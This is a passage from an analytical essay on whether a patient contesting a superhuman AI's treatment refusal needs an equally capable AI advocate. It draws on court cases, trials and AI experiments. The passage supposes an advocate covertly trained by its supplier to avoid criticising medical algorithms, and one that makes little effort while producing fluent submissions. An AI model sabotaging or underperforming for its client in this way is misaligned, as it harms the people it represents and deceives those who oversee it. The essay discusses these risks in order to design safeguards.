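Two later trials in Massachusetts eviction cases also suggest that the forum matters. J-PAL, a research centre that summarises randomised trials of social programmes, reports that an offer of full representation helped occupants in a District Court keep their homes and pay less. Lawyers made no measurable difference in a Housing Court trial, possibly because a housing specialist there led the mediation forcefully and the judge encouraged people to settle, leaving lawyers little room to affect the result. New York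 City later began offering free lawyers to poorer tenants area by area. *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* uses court data from 2016 to 2019 to show that tenants who got lawyers this way were less likely to face judgments giving the landlord possession. That study was not randomised, but it covered a far larger programme than the 1993 trial.

These studies compared having a lawyer with not having one. None compared a good lawyer with a brilliant one, and every opponent was human, so the results cannot show what happens when the opponent is far more capable than any of the lawyers. The studies also did not measure whether the right side won. The lawyers in New York may have won cases for tenants who had good defences, or won delays and concessions for tenants who simply owed the rent.

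They do suggest that the third premise is too broad. Suppose the resident's file contains another patient's blood test. A human lawyer could find and prove that mistake, however capable the administrator is. In a friendly tribunal, the resident might be able to do so without a lawyer. The premise is much stronger when the mistake is in the estimate itself, because a lawyer who cannot follow the reasoning cannot show where it went wrong.

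Lawyers already have trouble challenging evidence from software that makes no arguments. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who worked in or with US public defence, which provides lawyers to criminal defendants who cannot afford them. They asked about software the government uses to produce evidence, such as facial recognition, gunshot detection and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. The defenders struggled to find out how developers had tested the software, and they met judges and jurors who accepted its results uncritically. Some had seen prosecutors or software companies withdraw the evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the software rigorously.

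The defenders benefited from specialists, who told them which information to request and where the output might be wrong, and helped them explain the problem in court. But there were too few specialists, and defence offices often could not afford them. Public defenders are also short of time. Jin and Salehi cite a report that lawyers in New Orleans at one point averaged seven minutes per client on minor charges.

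The interviews cover a small group's experience with tools that are now several years old, and they do not show how often a challenge failed for lack of an expert. But they suggest that a human lawyer needs a specialist to contest a machine's output, and the resident's lawyer may be unable to find a human who understands the administrator.

The lawyer might instead use an AI system as her specialist. If that system were about as capable as the administrator, it would be doing the work of an AI advocate, with a human presenting the result. Panel members may find it easier to question a person, but a lawyer who only half understands an argument will struggle when the administrator replies to it. In either case, the resident's chances would depend on a machine of similar ability to the administrator, so the arrangement supports the third premise more than it refutes it.

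### Whether equal capability would close the gap

The fourth premise is partly true by definition. With an equally capable advocate, the resident would no longer lose because her side had failed to think of something. Such an advocate could probably exist, because if engineers can build the administrator, they can run a second copy of it and instruct the copy to argue for her.

A copy might share the original's blind spots, though, and would come from the same supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry about politics, that even if both sides had the most capable systems, the companies that built them could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models would argue for. A supplier could do the same here without obvious sabotage, for example by training the advocate to avoid criticising medical algorithms. The resident's advocate would then fail on her case despite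 passing every general test of ability.

Two equally capable systems can still have unequal chances of winning. The administrator begins with a decision in its favour and perhaps with the panel's trust, while the advocate has to show that something went wrong. The same is true in ordinary litigation, and fairness does not require each side to win half the time. If the refusal was correct, the resident should usually lose. The premise requires only that a difference in ability should no longer decide the case. For that, the two systems would also need comparable information and resources.

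Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this, since no participant in their experiments heard from two competing persuaders. There is direct evidence that AI systems can out-argue people, but these experiments leave open whether a second AI system would cancel the effect of the first or only double the number of claims the listener has to sort out.

### If the administrator is nearly always right

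Each appeal takes time and money. If the administrator makes far fewer mistakes than any panel would, an appeal also gives a panel of three people a chance to replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. Let *e* be the share of contested refusals that are wrong, *b* the chance that the panel overturns a wrong refusal, and *a* the chance that it overturns a correct one. Appeals reduce the total number of wrong results only if

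*e* × *b* > (1 − *e*) × *a*.

Suppose 5% of 1,000 appealed refusals are wrong, and the panel is right 90% of the time on both wrong and correct refusals. It corrects 45 of the 50 wrong refusals but also overturns 95 of the 950 correct ones, so wrong results rise from 50 to 100. To reduce wrong results, the panel would have to overturn fewer than about 4.7% of the correct refusals.

The result changes if contested refusals are wrong more often than refusals in general. If 30% of them are wrong, the same panel would correct 270 mistakes and introduce 70, reducing wrong results from 300 to 100. There is some reason to expect a higher error rate, since people with a specific complaint are more likely to appeal and a good advocate would advise against a hopeless case. Greiner and Pattanayak say that roughly a third of the clients the Harvard bureau reached had been wrongly refused benefits at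 first and would eventually have the refusal reversed. A superhuman administrator should do much better than a state benefits office, but a high proportion of its mistakes could still be among the decisions people appeal.

It is also unclear how anyone would know that the administrator was nearly always right. The hospital sees how treated patients fare, but it never learns whether a refused patient would have benefited. A system could have an excellent record on the patients it accepted and still be badly wrong about some of those it refused. Appeals would give outsiders a way to look for such mistakes, though a panel's decision to overturn a refusal would not prove that the refusal was mistaken.

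Giving people advocates can cause harmful delays. In New York, cases lasted about 111 days for tenants assigned to get lawyers and 82 days for the others, although the first group's cases later produced fewer motions to reopen. In Massachusetts, a two-week delay probably made some people wait longer for money they should already have had. A patient may not be able to wait that long. AI advocates would presumably prepare a case much faster than human lawyers do, so most of the delay would come from the panel.

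All of this assumes that the purpose of a hearing is to get the right result. On that view, the resident has no complaint if the hospital abolishes appeals because they do more harm than good. Many people would still feel that the hospital had wronged her. An authority that takes something vital from a person should respect her enough to let her respond, even when her response is unlikely to change anything, because the decision is about her life and she is supposed to accept it.

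*The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (Fuller, 1978) defines adjudication by how it lets people take part. It guarantees the affected person a chance to influence the decision through proofs and reasoned arguments. Lon Fuller contrasts a court with a livestock judge at an agricultural fair, who may be impartial and very accurate, but nobody has a right to argue with her before she awards the prize. Under Fuller's definition, an administrator that allowed no appeals would not be adjudicating, even if its decisions were impartial and accurate.

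It is less obvious that respect requires an *equally capable* advocate. The resident might feel more respected if a human listened to her for an hour than if two machines debated her prognosis in terms she could not follow. But Fuller thinks the proceeding becomes a farce if the decision makes no pretence to rationality, because the person's only way of taking part is to offer reasons. It would be almost as much of a farce if the panel listened kindly to a resident who had no realistic chance of making the argument that would show she was right. So respect seems to require an advocate that is good enough to make her participation count and that she can understand and direct. The main reason to make the advocate as capable as the administrator is then accuracy.

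Fuller's theory also gives a reason against holding this kind of hearing. He thought courts were badly suited to problems he called polycentric, in which each part of a decision affects all the others. His example is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums "in equal shares". Which museum should get the Renoir depends on which gets the Cézanne, so the museums cannot usefully argue about one picture at a time. Treatment places are similar, because if the panel gives one to the resident, another patient who is not at the hearing must wait.

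Fuller accepted that almost every case has some effects of this kind and that cases differ only in degree. A panel could limit these effects by reviewing only whether the administrator applied its own standard correctly to the resident, and not the standard itself or the number of places. But if she won, someone else would still lose a place, and the administrator is the only party at the hearing with a reason to speak for that person. This is a reason to strengthen the resident's side rather than weaken the administrator's.

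## What would have to be equal: information, tools, computing power and time

If the resident's advocate were a second copy of the administrator, the two would reason equally well, but the administrator could still have an advantage. It might hold the records of every patient the hospital had ever treated, while the advocate had only a thirty-page file. The administrator might also have had years to study who benefits from the treatment, and have a thousand times as much computing power for each appeal.

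Courts have little experience comparing computing power, but they have often decided how much of one side's information the other side should see. In a case from Iceland, the side with more information also had a better tool for searching it.

### Twenty million e-mails

*Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019) concerned the prosecution of four business executives after the collapse of the Icelandic bank Kaupþing. The prosecutor had collected data that included an estimated 20 million e-mails, and used a program called Clearwell to search it. Investigators went through the documents "tagged" by keyword searches and put the ones they considered potentially relevant into an investigation file. The prosecution submitted about 6,300 pages to the court.

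The defence could read the investigation file and the executives' own e-mails but could not search the full collection or the tagged documents. The authorities refused to provide a list of the tagged documents because none existed. The executives argued that equality of arms entitled them to look for evidence in the same data as the prosecution. They cited another case from the financial crisis in which, they said, the defence disproved a claim about an unsecured loan only after it was allowed to search certain e-mails. The government replied that the data contained private information about other people, and that equality of arms does not give defendants the powers of the police.

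The European Court of Human Rights accepted that prosecutors with a vast amount of raw material may sift it, but said that the defence should in principle have a say in what counts as relevant. It saw no problem with the lack of access to the full collection, because the prosecution did not know what was in there either and so had no advantage, and the executives had not named any issue that a search might clarify. Refusing a further search of the tagged documents would in principle be a problem, because investigators had reviewed and discarded some of them without involving the defence or a judge. However, the executives had never formally asked a court to order such a search or suggested any keywords, and the Court found no violation. The vote was six to one, according to the Finnish Bar Association's *EIT* (2019).

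Judge Pavli, dissenting in *Case of Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), thought that asking the defence to be specific about millions of documents was like asking for the exact location of a needle in a haystack. On this view, the defence should be able to run its own searches, with capacities comparable to the prosecution's, without having to fight for permission. Prosecutors might also have to index the material and point out anything they know of that helps the defence. Even then, Pavli noted, the prosecution would usually have had more time with the material, more people to analyse it and better knowledge of its contents.

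An AI advocate could probably meet the majority's demand for specifics. It could read the resident's file and propose thousands of precise searches within an hour, whereas the Icelandic lawyers apparently proposed none. But the majority's other reason, that the Icelandic prosecutors had not read most of what they held, does not apply to her appeal, because a superintelligent administrator could have read every record in the hospital. Someone who has to search an archive is at a disadvantage against an opponent who already knows everything in it, even if both have the same software. Pavli's standard fits that situation better, although it was one judge's view in a criminal case.

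The ruling may be the closest the Court has come to a dispute about AI tools. In *AI and Procedural Guarantees in the European Court of Human Rights*, Boutier and Maganaris report that a search of the Court's database found only one case explicitly related to AI, and they build their study around *Einarsson*. But Clearwell helped people find documents rather than argue for their conclusions.

### Evidence that one side cannot test

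*Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023) concerned a former teacher whom Turkish courts had convicted of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, mostly because he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The intelligence service had obtained data from the app's server and concluded that only members of the organisation used the app. The teacher could read the reports the courts relied on, but not the raw data behind them. He asked for an independent examination of that data and got no answer.

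The European Court of Human Rights did not say that the teacher should have received all the data. Disclosure covers anything the authorities hold that might help the defence, including material nobody has looked at, but it does not extend to an entire mass of data. A court that withholds material must make up for the harm with other safeguards. The Turkish courts never told the teacher why he could not have the data. They also decided his appeal without waiting for the contents of his own messages, and did not address his argument that anyone could download ByLock from public sites until early 2016. The Court found a breach of the right to a fair trial by 16 votes to one, according to the press release *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023).

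The court had no sufficient grounds to doubt that he had used ByLock, because phone records supported that finding. His trial was still unfair because he could not properly contest the evidence or what the national courts inferred from it. The resident might likewise agree with every fact in her file and still need to test how the administrator concluded from them that she was unlikely to benefit. A report on her prognosis would not be enough, for the same reason that the ByLock reports were not.

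The Court also said that when the defence cannot test evidence itself, judges must examine it even more closely. A human panel could not examine a superhuman estimate that closely. An independent expert might, but would probably have to be another AI system.

*Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017) is less favourable to the resident, and it matters more to her because it was not a criminal case. An official at the Czech Ministry of Defence lost his security clearance because of an intelligence report he was not allowed to see, and nobody told him even in outline what it accused him of. The European Court of Human Rights said a summary would have been desirable but found no violation, by ten votes to seven. The Czech judges had seen the classified documents, could consider points he had not raised, and could order disclosure if they thought the secrecy unjustified.

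Five of the dissenting judges objected that he had to defend himself without seeing the evidence and that the court had in effect become his advocate. The intelligence service had chosen what went into the file, so the court could check only what the service gave it. Judge Wojtyczek, who agreed with the result, thought that an active court can compensate for some inequalities but not all.

The region would have an obvious reason for secrecy in the resident's appeal, since the records she wants for comparison belong to other patients. It could offer to show them only to the panel. That was enough in *Regner*, where the judges could read an intelligence report and decide whether it was detailed and relevant. But the panel's three members could not assess thousands of medical records, and a model that drew on all of them, in the same way.

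An AI advocate would allow a better compromise than a human lawyer could, because it could examine the records inside the hospital's own computer system and take out only anonymous comparisons. Neither the resident nor any other person would have to read the records. But the advocate would then have information about her case that it could not share with her, which would make it harder for her to direct it.

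### What the resident's advocate would need

To contest the refusal of treatment, the advocate would need at least:

- the resident's complete file, including any results that the administrator had but did not use;
- the criteria, meaning the threshold, the method of estimating benefit and any exceptions;
- comparable cases, both accepted and refused, with whatever the hospital knows about how those patients fared;
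- the means to rerun the decision with changed facts.

The first two items would let the advocate check whether the administrator had the right facts and applied its own rules. The comparable cases might show that the administrator was wrong about patients like her, and the reruns would show which facts the refusal depended on.

The Council of Europe has endorsed parts of this list in a handbook on AI and human rights. It suggests that a party should know what role an AI system plays in the proceedings, what criteria it uses and how it could affect the result. It adds that a fair hearing is likely to require that the party can challenge the system's scientific validity, biases and errors, and warns that trade secrets may prevent this. It also recognises that parties to civil cases may have unequal means to use AI tools, but does not say how equal those means would have to be.

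EU law mainly provides explanations, as in the Austrian credit case. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither Article 86 nor the Austrian ruling gives the affected person access to comparable cases or a way to rerun the decision. A firm can explain a result by saying how different data would have changed it, but the firm would presumably choose which changes to describe.

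Being able to choose the changes is useful, but the number of possible tests grows quickly. Suppose the resident's file has 40 entries, each with one plausible alternative value. Changing the entries one at a time takes 40 runs. Changing every pair takes another 780, and trying all combinations would take about 1.1 trillion. A capable advocate would test only the promising combinations, but it would still depend on how many runs the hospital allowed and who paid for them. The administrator can rerun its own decision at any time, so it has an advantage even if both sides have the same tools.

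### Head starts and deadlines

Reading time would probably matter much less than it does now, because an AI advocate could perhaps read all the evidence before the first hearing. In *Rook v. Germany* (2019), a criminal case, the authorities had produced about 80,000 items of surveillance data and seized 14 million electronic files. The Court unanimously held that the defence had had sufficient time and access, according to BayRVR's *Right to disclosure of evidence under modern data circumstances* (2019). Looking at each file for one second would take a person 162 days without a break, so sufficient time can hardly mean enough time to read everything.

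The administrator's head start would be harder to remove, because it would have been refining its method for years before the resident appealed. Her advocate would lack whatever the administrator had learned since installation if it were a copy of the original system. A more recent copy would solve that problem, provided the hospital also handed over the administrator's notes on cases like hers.

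Some evidence takes the same time to obtain no matter how intelligent the advocate is. If the advocate suspects that a blood test was wrong, the resident has to give another sample and wait for the laboratory. Suppose that takes three weeks and she has a month to reply. The advocate has about a week to notice the problem and arrange the test, while the administrator could have ordered the same test at any time before refusing her. A fair deadline would therefore have to allow time for the slowest important evidence, but a very sick resident might not be able to wait that long.

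Extra computing power can only partly make up for a short deadline. The advocate could divide its work among many copies of itself, but some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. If a tenth of the work has to be done in sequence, adding computers cannot make the whole job more than ten times faster.

### Unequal computing power

AI systems generally do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power, for example to reason for longer or to try several approaches at once. A wealthy institution could therefore get better results from a model than an individual using the same one.

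*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that people could gradually lose influence as AI systems take over their roles in the economy and government. Among other remedies, it recommends developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition that is displacing them. Jan Kulveit, a co-author, later argued in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* that such delegates would help but would not be enough.

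Kulveit argues that companies and governments would presumably have AI representatives too, and could spend far more on running them. Companies can already hire better lawyers, but an individual can sometimes outsmart a company because even its cleverest employee is only human. That limit would disappear if the company could buy as much machine reasoning as it wanted. Kulveit expects a cheap personal model to lose to a corporate one running at full power, though he admits that this is unclear and that nobody has a good theory of how such differences affect bargaining. His research group tried to study the question experimentally but had to cut the work back almost to nothing for lack of funding.

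Kulveit also argues that equal capability would not solve coordination problems. A company's AI system might be no better than an individual's, but the company could run many of them, all sharing information and working towards the same goal. Individuals' representatives would each serve a different person with different aims. He concludes that people would need something like a state committed to empowering them.

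One reader replied that a government could run the whole system and give each citizen an equally powerful AI representative. They would debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. This reader agreed with Kulveit that open competition between privately owned systems would go badly. Another reader thought that representatives could coordinate much better than human negotiators, at least if the people they represented shared the same values. Someone else doubted that equal advisers would be enough, because rich people can follow strategies that require capital.

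Equal, publicly provided representatives seem more practical for a hearing than for a whole economy. A tribunal can set rules, limit what each side submits and refuse to hear a party that breaks the rules. Money would still matter, since a rich patient could pay for a private scan, but it would matter less than it does in business. However, the state is often the opponent. If a public hospital refused the resident and the same government set her advocate's budget, the government would have an obvious reason to keep that budget small. Governments face the same conflict of interest when they fund legal aid for people who want to sue them.

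### Would the weaker side notice?

*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, gives some idea of what happens when agents of unequal ability represent people. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each of them $100. An AI model interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained with one another for a week without consulting them. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

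The researchers ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants did not know about this difference when they rated the results.

People with the stronger model made about two more deals each than people with the weaker one. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. The stronger model sold one broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bike to the same person for $38.

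People hardly seemed to notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of the mixed markets and the weaker one in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred their results with the weaker one, a split that could easily have been chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference, so people could not make up for a weaker model by giving it tougher instructions.

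Anthropic calls this experiment a pilot with a self-selected group, and the participants worked for Anthropic, which made the models. They were trading miscellaneous items with colleagues, and no judge was involved. The experiment also compared two different models, so it does not show what would happen if one side ran the same model for longer than the other. A patient who lost an appeal would know that she had lost, but she might be no better than these employees at telling whether a stronger advocate would have won.

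If so, the resident's satisfaction with her advocate would be poor evidence that it was good enough. Someone would have to check directly which version of the model each side used and how much computing power each had. Those are among the easier facts to verify, as long as the hospital keeps honest records and an outsider can inspect them.

### One administrator and a million challengers

The method behind a decision may affect many people. When the Court ruled on the ByLock evidence, about 8,500 similar applications were pending, according to its announcement, *Judgment concerning Türkiye* (2023). Courthouse News' *Using an encrypted messaging app isn't enough evidence of terrorism* (2025) reports that in 2025 the Court found Türkiye had violated the right to a fair trial of 239 other people. A single administrator that allocated treatment for a whole country could face many more challenges.

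Suppose a million people appeal in one year, and the administrator has 100 million hours of computing time to respond. It spends 20 million hours on work it can reuse across appeals, such as studying the weaknesses of its method and preparing answers to common objections. That leaves 80 hours for each appeal.

There are at least three ways to define an equal advocate in this situation. One rule would give every challenger the same model but guarantee no set amount of computing time. Another would match the computing time the administrator spends on the individual case. A third would give challengers as a group the same total computing time as the administrator and let their advocates pool some of it.

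To see how differently these rules can work, suppose there are two kinds of mistake, with invented figures for the chance of finding each. Some patients have an error in their own file, and each hour of searching gives the advocate a 3% chance of finding it, so an advocate that searches for *h* hours finds it with probability 1 − 0.97^*h*. The administrator's method also has a flaw that affects everybody, which the advocate has a one in a million chance of finding per hour.

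| Rule | Hours for each challenger | Total hours for challengers | Chance of finding an error in one's own file | Challengers who learn of the flaw in the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, with a one-hour allowance | 1 | 1 million | 3% | about 1 |
| Same computing budget per case | 80 | 80 million | 91% | about 80 |
| Same total budget, partly pooled | 80, plus 20 million shared | 100 million | 91% | almost certainly all |

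The same-model rule is cheap, and a state that adopted it could truthfully say that both sides had the same AI system. But in this example, the rule would leave nearly all the file errors undiscovered.

Matching the budget for each case fixes most of that problem. It does little about the flaw in the method, because a single advocate with 80 hours faces 20 million hours of general preparation. Counting each appeal's share of that preparation would add only 20 hours to the advocate's budget, which would raise the number of challengers who find the flaw from 80 to about 100.

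Pooling works better because the challengers' advocates can study the method together once and then use what they find in every case. A state could read "same total budget" as giving each challenger as much as the administrator has for everyone, but that would take 100 trillion hours, a million times the administrator's budget.

Much of the benefit of pooling comes from sharing what the advocates find, which takes few resources. Even if each challenger had only one hour, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the million advocates would find the flaw. Unless that advocate could share the discovery, one person might win while the rest lost because they lacked the same argument. This supports Kulveit's point about coordination, but it also suggests that a simple rule, such as publishing successful arguments, could solve part of the problem. The calculation assumes that the advocates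 search independently. If they are copies of one model, they may all overlook the same thing.

Equal budgets could still be too small. If the administrator and the advocate each spent one hour on an appeal, the contest would be equal, but the resident would have a 3% chance of finding an error in her file. The administrator would lose little, since its decision stands unless someone finds a mistake. This would hardly give her the "reasonable opportunity" that the European definition also requires. A budget rule would therefore need a minimum that does not depend on how much the administrator chooses to spend.

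The panels' time would also be scarce. If a panel spent only an hour on each appeal and sat for 1,600 hours a year, the country would need 625 panels to hear a million appeals a year. Extra computing power would produce more arguments, but the panels would have no more time to hear them, so a useful advocate would use much of its computing power to decide what to leave out.

Sharing is harder when the challengers are rivals. Suppose a flaw in the method makes it underestimate how much older patients benefit. Correcting the flaw would move some of them above the threshold, and because the number of places is fixed, some younger patients would lose theirs. A younger challenger might therefore prefer that the flaw stay hidden. An advocate that worked for all million people would have to decide whether to reveal it.

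## What it means for an AI advocate to be on the challenger's side

Giving each challenger a separate advocate would remove the conflict between rival patients, but each advocate would still have to work out what being on its client's side involves.

Suppose the administrator's low estimate depends heavily on a bad blood test from April. The result was bad because the resident had stopped taking her tablets for six weeks. They made her feel sick, and she had not told her doctor. She has been taking them again since May. She tells the advocate this in confidence, but she is afraid the panel will think her unreliable, so she asks the advocate to argue that the laboratory mixed up her sample.

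People who call an AI system "aligned" with its user may mean any of four things. If the advocate followed the challenger's instructions, it would blame the laboratory. If it did whatever served her interests, it would tell the panel about the tablets, because a test taken while she was off them is a poor guide to how she would do now. If it kept her confidences, it could not mention the tablets without her permission. And if it accepted the limits set by an advocate's duty to the tribunal, it could not blame the laboratory, because it has every reason to think that story is false.

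A conscientious human lawyer would refuse to make the accusation, explain why the truth is probably the resident's best argument, and let her decide whether to reveal it. If she said no, the lawyer would look for another honest argument and keep quiet about the tablets, if disclosure rules allowed it. The tribunal's rules limit the lawyer's methods, the client chooses the goals and which secrets to reveal, and the lawyer advises her on her interests. This division is a sensible starting point for an AI advocate too, but it works for human lawyers because clients can usually weigh the advice they get and the law protects what they say in private, and neither is assured when the advocate is a superhuman machine.

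### A lawyer who wanted to be left in peace

The European Convention gives people facing criminal charges a right to free legal assistance if they cannot pay for it and the interests of justice require it. In *Artico v. Italy* (1980), the European Court of Human Rights considered whether Italy had met this duty by appointing a lawyer who did nothing.

Ettore Artico, an accountant convicted of fraud and other offences, asked Italy's Court of Cassation to quash his convictions. In August 1972, one of its judges appointed a Mr Della Rocca to represent him. Della Rocca replied that he had other commitments, later cited his health, and eventually wrote that he had fulfilled his obligations and wanted to be left in peace. Artico repeatedly asked for a replacement. The court's registry apparently told him that a legal-aid lawyer had no right to refuse, so Della Rocca was still acting for him. In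 November 1973, the court rejected Artico's case without considering whether the time limit for the offences had expired, a point he had barely touched on in his own wordy papers. Two years later, the same court accepted that the time limit had expired for every offence except repeated fraud.

In Artico v. Italy, the Italian government argued that it had done enough by naming a lawyer. The European Court of Human Rights answered that the Convention promises "assistance" and not "nomination". It also did not require Artico to show that the lack of a lawyer had harmed his case, because nobody could prove what a different lawyer would have achieved.

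Both points would help the resident if the Court extended them to a civil appeal. An advocate that sent the panel the same standard letter for every challenger would be providing assistance in name only. The resident could hardly prove that a better advocate would have won, because she would first have to find the argument that her own advocate had missed.

However, the Court said that a state is not responsible for every failing of a legal-aid lawyer. The authorities must act once they know about a problem, and Artico could report one because Della Rocca openly refused to work. An AI advocate that made little effort would still write fluent submissions, so the resident might not notice anything to report.

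Intervening also carries a risk, because an official with access to an AI advocate might be able to change how it thinks. In *Daud v. Portugal*, another criminal case, the European Court of Human Rights considered what courts must do about an appointed lawyer's manifest failings while respecting the independence of the Bar. A judge can replace a human lawyer but cannot change how she thinks. It would be safer if the state could only replace a failing AI advocate, and if someone independent of the hospital supplied the new one.

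### An advocate she does not want

The resident might prefer to speak for herself. In *Correia de Matos v. Portugal* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights allowed Portugal to impose a lawyer on a defendant who was a lawyer by training and wanted to defend himself against a charge of insulting a judge. The French text of the judgment records the Portuguese court's reasoning that an accused person has a right to an independent lawyer, which would not be effective if he could defend himself.

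A government could use reasoning similar to that in *Correia de Matos v. Portugal* to make AI advocates compulsory, since a person who turned one down would almost certainly be outmatched. But the case only weakly supports this. The vote was nine to eight, and Staes (2018) criticises the judgment for leaving the Court at odds with the United Nations Human Rights Committee on the right to defend oneself. The case also concerned a human lawyer, whose reasoning the defendant could have followed and disputed.

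There is a good argument for leaving the choice to the resident. If a hearing is meant partly to respect her, she should be free to make her case in her own words, even if that makes her less likely to win. The power to dismiss an advocate is also one of the few ways a client can make it listen to her.

### Secrets told to a machine

The resident told her advocate about the tablets because she expected it to keep the secret, but the law may not allow that. In 2026, several US courts issued conflicting rulings on whether the other side can obtain a person's conversations with an AI system.

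Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned he was a target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and his lawyers tried to keep the prosecution from reading them. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected the documents. The privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the doctrine covers material prepared for litigation.

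The claim of privilege failed because Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also could not expect confidentiality, since Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect users' conversations, train its models on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Work-product protection failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff added that if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

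Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that the ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI tools can provide. For example, if the administrator could read the resident's conversations with her advocate, the resident would have to choose between hiding facts from the advocate and revealing them to the administrator.

People who represent themselves have done better. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a Michigan case, the defendants demanded all information about a woman's use of AI tools in her lawsuit. She replied that they "cannot discover what I think", according to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*. The judge refused the demand and called AI programs "tools, not persons", according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes on Whether AI-Generated Materials Warrant Work Product*.

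Courts in New York and Texas have since protected litigants' AI conversations too. The National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026) describes a ruling that stopped a man's opponents from getting his prompts directly from the AI provider. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the Texas judge expressly disagreed with a federal court that had found a waiver.

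These are trial-level decisions, and they concern work product rather than attorney-client privilege, as Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) points out. Their reasoning also may not apply to an AI advocate. If a chatbot is a tool like a notebook, what a person types into it is part of her own thinking. But an advocate that questions her, advises her and argues before a panel is much more like someone she confides in. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends *Heppner* on similar grounds. The resident's conversations with an AI advocate could therefore lose both kinds of protection, because the advocate is too independent to count as her notebook and isn't qualified to count as her lawyer.

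The Colorado case *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026) raised an issue close to equality of arms. Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a discrimination suit against his former employer, complained that the company wanted to restrict his use of AI while its law firm kept its own AI systems. Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that his preparation with AI could be protected. She observed that powerful AI might for the first time let people manage being both party and advocate. But Morgan had to name the tool he used, and he could not put the company's confidential information into any mainstream AI tool. A similar order in the resident's appeal could leave her with an advocate that was not allowed to read the evidence, unless the state provided one on a secure system.

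US rulings do not bind European tribunals. According to legalblog.ie, when an accused person in a European criminal case could not communicate confidentially with a lawyer, judges consider how this affected the proceedings overall, including how a court used the person's statements. It is unclear how they would treat an advocate that is not a lawyer. Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026) notes that American courts seem to be applying old doctrines rather than creating special rules for AI. A state that wanted people to confide in AI advocates would probably have to pass a law to protect those conversations.

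### Whose instructions come first

A company would have developed the advocate's model, and a legal aid office or the hospital itself might deploy it. Either could give it instructions that conflict with the resident's.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should handle such conflicts. Claude should generally follow reasonable instructions from an "operator", a business or organisation that deploys it, even if they restrict what it does for users. But operators may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions in a "chain of command" that puts OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's.

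Under either document, the deploying organisation usually prevails over the user in an ordinary conflict. That is reasonable for an airline's chatbot, which doesn't need to discuss tax law just because a customer asks, but much less reasonable for an advocate. Suppose the legal aid office told the advocate to dispute only the facts in a patient's file and never the treatment threshold. The office might have a respectable motive, such as saving the panel's time, and the advocate would probably comply. Anthropic's rule would at least ensure that the patient heard about the restriction and could look elsewhere, but that would help little if no other advocate is as capable as the administrator.

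The two companies wrote these documents to guide general-purpose models, not courtroom advocates. An advocate would need a different order of priority, with the tribunal's rules first, the client's instructions second and the deploying organisation's wishes well below both. It is harder to decide where the developer's rules should rank, because a ban on faking evidence protects the panel, but other rules might protect the developer's own products.

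In law, a fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests before their own, such as a doctor, trustee or lawyer. Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), argued that online companies should owe fiduciary duties to the people whose data they collect. Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), replied that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users.

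Their objection would apply to a company selling AI advocates to hospitals, since the hospital pays and the patient does not. It is weaker if a public body or a charity runs the advocate with money the hospital cannot cut.

The more basic difficulty is that a duty needs someone who can be held to it. Rakoff quoted the view that the privileges courts recognise require a trusting *human* relationship, in a lawyer's case with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties and is subject to discipline. A tribunal cannot fine a model or take away its livelihood. It could place the duty on a human lawyer who supervised the advocate, which might also bring the resident's conversations within the possibility that *Heppner* left open. That lawyer could reasonably answer for conflicts of interest and leaks, but not for the quality of arguments she did not understand.

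### Who is contesting the decision?

After studying the file, the advocate might conclude that the refusal was right. Larry English faced a similar problem when he defended Robert McCoy against triple murder charges in Louisiana. English thought the evidence was strong and hoped that admitting the killings to the jury might save McCoy from a death sentence (Rubin, 2018, *Lawyer Couldn't Concede Guilt in Death Penalty Case*). McCoy maintained his innocence and objected to the plan at every opportunity.

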